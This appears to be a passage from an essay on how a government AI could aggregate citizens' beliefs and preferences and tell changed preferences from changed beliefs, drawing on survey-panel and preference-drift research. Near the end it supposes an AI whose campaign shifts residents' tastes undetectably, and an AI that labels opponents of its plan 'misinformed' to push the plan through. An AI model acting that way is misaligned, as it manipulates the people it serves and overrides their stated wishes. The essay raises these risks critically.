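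Philippe Mongin derived related impossibility results in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), but he later questioned whether the AI, or any planner, should respect unanimous agreement. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) argues that unanimity has little authority if people agree only because their disagreements about facts and values happen to cancel out. Ann and Ben both want the insurance scheme because each thinks the other is wrong about the odds. At least one of them is badly mistaken, and together they are certain to lose 0.2.

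Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler drew a similar conclusion in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). In one of their examples, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They require a planner to respect unanimity only when the options depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probabilities. Under some technical conditions, the planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its belief a weighted average of individual beliefs. An AI following this rule could reject the insurance scheme. But the theorem does not determine the belief weights, so someone would still have to decide how much an engineer's opinion of the pipes should count compared with a shopkeeper's.

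If the AI averages people's beliefs, its response to a new signal depends on whether it averages before or after updating. Suppose the routine water test raises an alarm. If the AI first averages Ann's and Ben's beliefs to 50 percent and then updates, it puts the chance of a fault at 87.5 percent. If Ann and Ben update first, they arrive at 96.6 and 63.6 percent, which average to 80.1 percent. The two methods agree only if the AI changes the weights. Before the test, Ann gave an alarm a probability of 58 percent and Ben gave it 22 percent. Weighting their updated beliefs in that proportion, 72.5 percent for Ann and 27.5 percent for Ben, gives 87.5 percent. Under Bayes' rule, then, the person who predicted the signal better gains influence over the AI's belief.

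Andrew Critch found that if the AI has to respect unanimity in full, better predictions also gain a person influence over its goals. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), he considers people with different beliefs and utilities who jointly build one AI. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives someone a higher expected utility without giving someone else a lower one, where each person calculates expected utility with their own beliefs. Critch proved that every such policy corresponds to a set of starting weights w_j, one for each person j. After history h, the policy chooses the action a that maximizes

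Σ w_j P_j(h) E_j[ U_j | h, a ]

where P_j(h) is the probability that person j's beliefs gave to the signals so far, given the AI's actions, and E_j is the expectation under that person's beliefs. If everyone starts with the same beliefs, P_j(h) is the same for all of them and their relative weights never change. Otherwise, the AI gives more and more weight to the utility of those whose beliefs predicted the signals best.

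With equal starting weights, Ann's utility counts 2.6 times as much as Ben's after the alarm. Suppose ten more signals then arrive, and Ann had given each a probability of 80 percent while Ben had given each 20 percent. Her relative weight rises by another factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the AI would then sacrifice almost any interest of Ben's for a slight benefit to Ann. Ben would have accepted this bet at the start, because he expected the signals to increase his influence over the AI instead.

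Such an arrangement may be reasonable for two companies that can look after themselves when they negotiate over a joint system. It fits poorly with Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, which requires the ranking of social states to stay the same when two people swap names. If Ann and Ben swapped utilities in every state, the AI's ranking would change, because her utility now has a larger weight than his. Citizens also do not choose their priors. People with little schooling or poor access to news would tend to predict the signals worse, so a government AI with Critch's weights would gradually stop serving them.

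## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief or a changed fact

A government AI that surveys people for many years will see their ratings rise and fall. If preferences can change and nobody sees the whole social state, a lower rating for a policy could mean that people want something different, that they expect something different, or that the policy has stopped working.

Suppose a city plans to replace its buses with minibuses that passengers order by phone. If the service works, people wait five minutes, and if it doesn't, they wait half an hour. One resident rates life with the working service at 0.8 and life with long waits at 0.3. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the service will work, so she rates the plan at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. A year later she rates it at 0.50. She has always rated keeping the buses at 0.60.

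She may have lost confidence in the service. If she now puts the chance of success at 40 percent, her report is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Or she may still put the chance of success at 80 percent but have come to dislike sharing a small vehicle with strangers. If she now rates a working service at 0.55, her report is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 0.50.

| Cause of the lower report | Chance of success she assumes | Actual chance | Her utility if it works | Actual value of the plan to her | Better choice for her |
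|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences changed | 80% | 80% | 0.55 | 0.50 | Keep the buses |
| She was misinformed | 40% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.70 | Introduce the minibuses and show her the evidence |
| Half the drivers quit, and she knows | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.50 | Keep the buses, or hire drivers first |

An AI that takes her report at face value keeps the buses in every case, which leaves her 0.10 a year worse off if she was misinformed. An AI that assumes fixed preferences and relies on its old forecast introduces the minibuses in every case, which leaves her 0.10 a year worse off in the other two cases. If her preferences did change, the AI also needs a rule for whether the new ones count, especially if the AI caused the change.

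### Asking about a fully described outcome

Asking her to rate the plan again would not help. As long as she rates long waits at 0.3, she would give the same report for any belief p and utility g that satisfy p(g − 0.3) = 0.2. A 50 percent chance of success and a utility of 0.7 would also fit.

The AI can instead ask her to rate one fully described outcome, in which the minibus always comes within five minutes, the fare is the same as today, and so on. If she answers 0.8, her preferences have not changed, so her expectations must have. If she answers 0.55, her preferences have changed. The AI should also ask about the half-hour wait, in case that rating has changed. From the two answers and her report on the plan, it can calculate how likely she thinks the plan is to succeed.

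The AI still needs evidence about the service itself, such as staffing records or a trial in one district, to find out whether she is right about that chance. Her answer may be part of that evidence, since a resident whose neighbour drives a minibus may know more than the AI. The AI should also ask her directly how likely she thinks success is. If she gives 0.8 and 0.3 for the two outcomes and 80 percent for the chance of success, but still rates the plan at 0.50, either the descriptions must have left out something she cares about or she doesn't weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

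The description must also cover her own circumstances. Suppose she has injured her hip and can't climb into a minibus. She will rate the working service at 0.55, and the AI will record a change of preference, although she would have given the same rating a year ago if asked to imagine the injury. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's terms, the social state has changed but her utility function has not.

How often preferences change therefore depends partly on what one includes in the state. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went so far as to propose treating tastes as stable and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. On this view, someone who comes to love music has the same tastes as before and has become better at enjoying it. No survey can refute this description, but it doesn't make the AI's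 task easier, because the AI then has to predict how people's experience will develop.

### Noise in moral judgments

People do not always give the same answer twice, even when a question describes everything. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time.

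Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, between 6 and 20 percent of their answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual choice. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured the same patient and higher when the features were evenly split. The descriptions never changed, so new information about the patients cannot explain the differences.

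Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided. But the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

This instability made people harder to predict. One group of participants was less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models. A neural network trained on a participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this unstable group than for participants who were stable in both respects. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, though that model did worse for all groups. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict the random part of an answer. However, the unstable group's error rates also tended to rise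 with time since training, which random answers alone would not cause.

The choices did not show why people changed. Some participants relied more and more on the one feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right and suggest asking people for their reasons too.

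### Lasting change over several years

Two weeks is a short time compared with the decades over which a government AI would plan. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart. If someone answers yes, then no, the third answer helps show whether they really changed their mind. If they did, the third answer should also be no. If the switch came from a passing mood or a slip, the third answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

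In three interviews, 2,259 people answered whether abortion should be legal after rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that the difference, 18, is the number who changed their minds for good. The number should probably be about 37, because all 37 would repeat their new answer and so would half of the other 220, which adds up to 147. This is still under 2 percent of the sample.

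They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions, and counted no question with a rate of lasting change above 5 percent. Attitudes to gay rights were a clear exception, with evidence of lasting change on all six questions. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three panels separately with a different method. Stable attitudes fitted the data better in 71 percent of 536 cases, and lasting change did in 16 percent.

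The question about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the strongest evidence of lasting change. Almost all of that evidence came from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. People may have applied the same standards to a different president. If so, an AI that recorded a change in preferences would have been wrong, because the change was in the facts. Answers about whether the government spends too much or too little have the same problem, because spending changes between interviews.

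Longer studies find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, found strong support for lasting changes within individuals, along with substantial fluctuation from year to year. But the lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that people in Lersch's data changed by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Its analysis of 609 questions from five countries also found that lasting change was common but generally small.

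If utilities behaved like these attitudes and had a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, they would change by about 0.0014 a year. That is well below 0.005 a year, the rate at which drift could lower total welfare by a tenth of its range when γ = 0.9. But the average does not describe exceptions such as gay rights, and utilities for a policy that depends on one of them could drift much faster. Attitude questions also measure opinions on single issues, whereas the welfare model requires a rating of a whole social state.

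On this evidence, it is more accurate to assume that an individual adult's preferences are fixed than that a society's population is. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that most changes of this kind happen as younger generations replace older ones. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model leaves out this source of change because it excludes births and deaths.

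### When people use the scale differently

The resident's rating of the working service could also fall from 0.8 to 0.55 because she has become stricter with her numbers, even if she would be just as well off. Survey researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). In their data, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with their own ratings of the vignettes.

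To apply the method over time, the AI could ask the resident to rate the same two imaginary lives every year. Suppose she once rated them at 0.2 and 0.9 and now rates them at 0.1 and 0.625. If her new scale is a linear function of her old one, each new number is 0.75 times the old number minus 0.05. An old rating of 0.8 becomes 0.55, so her stricter use of the scale explains the whole fall.

The correction assumes that she rates herself and the imaginary people by the same standard, and that the vignettes mean the same to her as before. The second assumption can fail when her preferences change. If one of the imaginary people rides in crowded minibuses, her new dislike of minibuses lowers her rating of that person's life too, and the AI would remove a real change of preference as if it were a change of scale. The vignettes must therefore describe lives that she would rate the same despite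 her changing tastes, and the AI can't learn from the ratings alone which lives those are.

Health researchers face a similar problem when patients adapt to illness. Someone who has lost much of their mobility may report the same quality of life as before. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, distinguish changes in a patient's internal standards, in how much the patient values different parts of life, and in what the patient takes quality of life to mean. For a government AI, a change in standards is mostly a measurement problem, while a change in what the patient values is a change of preference.

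One test for a shift in patients' standards is to ask them after treatment to rate their earlier condition again. Suppose a patient reports 0.6 both before and after treatment, but now rates the earlier condition at 0.4. By the new standard, treatment improved the patient's life by 0.2, and the shift in standards hid the gain. The test relies on memory, however, and patients who believe that the treatment worked may remember their earlier condition as worse than it was.

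Frans Oort's *Using Structural Equation Modeling to Detect Response Shifts and True Change* (2005) avoids relying on memory. It treats a patient's scores for pain, energy, mood and so on as partly due to a common factor, such as general health. If only the mood score moves, the patient's standard for mood has probably shifted. If mood becomes more closely tied to the common factor, it has become more important to how the patient judges health. But the method works only if some scores stay comparable over time. If the patient becomes stricter about everything at once, the change will look like worse health.

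### Tracking preferences as a hidden state

The AI can treat both preferences and material facts as parts of the hidden state and update its beliefs about them after each report. This requires a model of how preferences change and how noisy the reports are. Suppose a person's utility for some outcome typically changes by 0.01 a year and each of her yearly answers has a random error of about 0.1. The best estimate then moves about a tenth of the way towards each new answer. If her utility suddenly drops by 0.25, the estimate takes seven years to fall by half that amount. The AI can track the average of a large population much faster if people's errors are independent.

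Bayes' rule cannot separate explanations that predict the same reports. Suppose the AI initially considers a change of belief four times as likely as a change of preference. When the resident's rating of the minibus plan falls to 0.50, both explanations fit equally well, so the odds stay at four to one however often she repeats the answer. The AI then asks about the working service, and she answers 0.55. If that answer is nine times as likely after a change of preference as after a change of belief, the probability that her preference changed rises from 20 to 69 percent.

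Recent systems track drifting preferences in much simpler settings. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) trains an agent to balance several objectives, such as speed and energy use, whose relative weights drift while it acts. The agent receives a noisy or delayed signal of the current weights. A neural network estimates the true weights from recent history, and the agent relies on this estimate more when the network is more certain. Bui and Huynh tested the method on simulated robots and on controlling a building's energy use. With drifting weights, it scored 4.45 on a simulated humanoid robot, compared with 3.37 for the next best method. On the building task, which has nine objectives and most resembles a public decision, it scored 7.08, compared with 7.03 for the next best method.

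Bui and Huynh also bound the error in the estimated weights. If each step moves the weights a fraction ρ of the way towards a new random target, an estimate from the last L steps has an expected error of at most

A/√L + (L + 1)ρ/√2

where A measures how noisy the evidence is. A longer history averages out more noise but includes more outdated evidence. With A = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the best length is about 79 steps and the bound is 0.17. If drift is eight times faster, the best length falls to 20 steps and the bound doubles to 0.34.

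The bound assumes that the agent could learn the weights from the history if the weights were fixed, so it treats the identification problem as solved. In the formal model, the rewards and costs the agent observes depend only on the state and its action. The agent's only evidence about the hidden weights is therefore the series of past signals, and it cannot notice if these are all wrong in the same way. The environment's rules also stay fixed, so the agent never has to decide whether the world or the preferences changed.

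In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) used ratings that real people gave to chatbots. Their system chooses which of 21 language models' answers to show each of 1,500 users and learns from the rating of the chosen answer. To simulate drift, they flipped some users' preferences. When the system predicts a user's ratings less accurately than usual, it lowers its confidence in its predictions for the kind of answer it got wrong and tries more alternatives. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating. Models that stopped learning before the flip scored 0.480, below the 0.537 from choosing at random.

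The system treats a surprising rating as a sign of changed preferences, although the user might have misread the answer or been in a bad mood. It reacts quickly, since the latest error makes up 70 percent of its running average, and it raises its uncertainty in about 40 percent of interactions. A false alarm does little harm, because the user sees one worse answer and the system soon gets another rating. False alarms would do far more harm in a city that reorganized its transport after every surprising survey. The city would also wait years for more evidence, and nobody could check its estimates against true preferences, which the designers of a simulation can do.

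### What data alone cannot settle

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that many combinations of goals and errors explain the same behaviour. A person who never saves money may not care about the future, or may care but plan badly. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the right one. An AI therefore has to assume something about how people reason before it can infer what they want.

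Assuming a fixed taste can help tell a changed preference from a changed belief. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, describes someone who is gradually learning how much she likes something while her underlying taste stays fixed. If she learns by Bayes' rule, her current rating is her best forecast of her later ones, because if she expected it to fall, she would already have lowered it. So if an AI can predict from information she also has that her ratings will fall every year, Bayesian learning about a fixed taste does not explain the fall. But people often learn too slowly, which makes their ratings predictable even when their tastes are fixed. And a taste that changes in random directions passes this test as if it were fixed.

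As in the water example, new information can help reveal people's utilities, but only if it doesn't change their tastes. If an independent audit raises the resident's estimate of the minibuses' chance of success from 40 to 80 percent without changing her tastes, and her report rises from 0.50 to 0.70, she must rate the working service at 0.8.

This inference would fail if the AI ran its own campaign, because the campaign may change both what she believes and what she likes. If it raised her estimate only to 60 percent, the same report of 0.70 means that she now rates the working service at 0.97. The AI has then made her like minibuses more, but this cannot be detected from her report on the plan.

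Pramanik's own model has a similar feedback loop, in which an observer infers people's preferences from their choices and the inference then changes those preferences. Pramanik argues that this can produce patterns of choice that no model with independently changing preferences can explain. If so, influence is detectable in principle. But the model's data are the probabilities of each choice after a given history, and a society has only one history from which to estimate them.

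Withholding the campaign from a random group of residents would help the AI estimate the campaign's effect. Suppose reports rise by 0.20 among residents who receive its messages and by 0.05 among those who don't. The campaign then seems to have added 0.15. But if residents in the second group heard about it from their neighbours and were half as affected, the campaign added 0.30 to the first group's reports, which would otherwise have fallen by 0.10. Even an accurate estimate would not separate the effect on beliefs from the effect on tastes. To separate them, someone would have to ask both groups to rate fully described outcomes before and after the campaign.

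The AI should not be the one to decide whether a lower rating reflects a changed preference or a mistaken belief. If it can attribute the rating to a mistaken belief, it can continue with any plan that people have turned against, on the grounds that they would approve if they had its information. The residents who were misinformed about the minibuses and those who had come to dislike them both reported 0.50, and an AI that scores well by introducing minibuses has an incentive to classify them all as misinformed.
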